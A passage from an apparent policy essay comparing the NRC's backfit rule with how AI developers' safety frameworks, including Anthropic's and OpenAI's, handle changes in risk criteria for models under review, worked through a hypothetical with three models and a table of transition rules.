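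The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged an earlier version of the rule in court. The court found that the rule improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The commission adopted a revised version in 1988 (NRC, 1998). The NRC can now consider cost when deciding whether to require improvements beyond adequate protection, but not when requiring a plant to reach that level.

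The rule can still slow safety improvements. Each analysis takes staff time, and a cheap change that makes a plant slightly safer may fail the test because the benefit isn't "substantial". The improvements lost this way are hard to count, since staff may never propose a change they expect to fail.

The exceptions do let the NRC act after a disaster. According to an NRC table of orders that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident, the commission required hardened vents on the grounds of adequate protection and used an "administrative exemption" to require instruments in spent fuel pools. Only a later order, for vents that could withstand a severe accident, relied on the ordinary test, which requires a substantial benefit that justifies the cost. The backfit rule is therefore more likely to block modest improvements before an accident than urgent ones afterwards. The exceptions also weaken the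 owner's protection, because the NRC can avoid the cost test by redefining what is adequate.

### Three models and a new limit

Kestrel enters review under version 1 of its developer's criteria, which requires the whole interval to be below 15 points. In week four, version 2 takes effect and lowers the limit to 10. The reviewers finish in week six. In week ten the developer submits Kestrel Lab, a successor fine-tuned for laboratory work. An older model, Merlin, is already on the market.

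In Kestrel Lab's trial, 40 of 200 volunteers succeed without the model and 52 of 200 with it. The table shows what would happen to all three models under different transition rules.

| Transition rule | Merlin: 10.5 points (6.3 to 14.7) | Kestrel: 4 points (−4.1 to 12.1) | Kestrel Lab: 6 points (−2.2 to 14.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the criteria in force when each review began | Keeps its pass | Passes | Fails |
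| Do the same, but let updates inherit the original model's criteria | Keeps its pass | Passes | Passes |
| Apply version 2 at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keep version 1 for existing models, and no exception applies | Keeps its pass | Passes | Fails |
| Keep version 1 for existing models, but an exception for serious danger applies | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Letting updates inherit the old criteria is the most dangerous choice. The developer could stay under version 1 for years by describing each new model as an update of Kestrel. Fine-tuning for laboratory work could also undermine the original review. Reviewers should therefore apply version 2 to Kestrel Lab, even if its developer considers it a minor release.

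Whether version 2 applies to Merlin and Kestrel should depend on why the developer lowered the limit. If it had learned that even a 10-point rise makes a serious attack much more likely, the exception should apply to both, because the danger does not depend on when a model entered review. If it only wanted a larger margin of safety, Kestrel could finish under version 1 and Merlin could keep its approval. The developer should decide this, with the outside approver's agreement, when it publishes version 2, because by week six it would already know which decision would let Kestrel pass.

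Merlin could stay on the market even if it failed. The criterion covers general release without extra safeguards, so the developer could add a filter by a fixed date, or run larger trials to show that the risk is low enough. If a new trial produced the same percentages as before, Kestrel would need about 370 volunteers in each group to pass version 2, and Kestrel Lab would need about 850.

None of this helps if the developer has let people download the model's weights, because the developer can't recall those copies or add a filter to them. Before releasing weights, the developer should check whether the model would also pass any stricter criteria already in draft.

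A time limit like the FAA's would stop a developer from submitting half-finished models just to lock in version 1. With a limit of eight weeks, Kestrel could still use version 1 in week six. If problems delayed approval until week 13, the criteria would have to date from week five or later, so version 2 would apply.

The developer also needs a rule for revisions that loosen a criterion. The rule could let a model under review move to the new version only if the model meets every criterion in it, including any that became stricter. Otherwise the developer could combine the easiest parts of both versions into a set of criteria that nobody had approved.

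### What the AI frameworks cover

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover every publicly deployed model, however old. Each report must also discuss whether certain decisions to use models internally still appear reasonable given new information. This is a useful check on past judgments, but the policy neither requires old models to meet new criteria nor sets a deadline for adding safeguards.

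The policy is less demanding about modified models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a new public model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed. A model like Kestrel Lab might not qualify, even if fine-tuning had made it more dangerous in one narrow field. Anthropic would then not have to publish an analysis of its risks until the next report.

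The policy's provisions on reviews and revisions contain no rule for which criteria apply to a model already under review. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so its staff and outside testers may have no time to prepare. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4. If a rule had kept the old criteria for models already under review, Anthropic would have had to meet the earlier standard or openly invoke an exception.

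Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company updates its safety report for a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that changes a model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. They don't include a change in OpenAI's own criteria, though the general wording might cover one. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

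Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exemption saves work on a report that may soon be obsolete, but people may keep using the old model long after its successor arrives. OpenAI's exemption for models fine-tuned from ones below its High threshold could also let a model like Kestrel Lab through with little scrutiny.

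OpenAI has reopened at least one decision about a model already in use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using on a limited basis for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reassess a model when new data appears.

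But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, like Anthropic's policy, does not specify which version of the criteria governs a review already under way. Since OpenAI has 30 days to publish a material update, a model could come out before outsiders know the criteria have changed. Both companies could fix this by adding a transition rule to their frameworks and stating in each system card which version they applied and when the review began.
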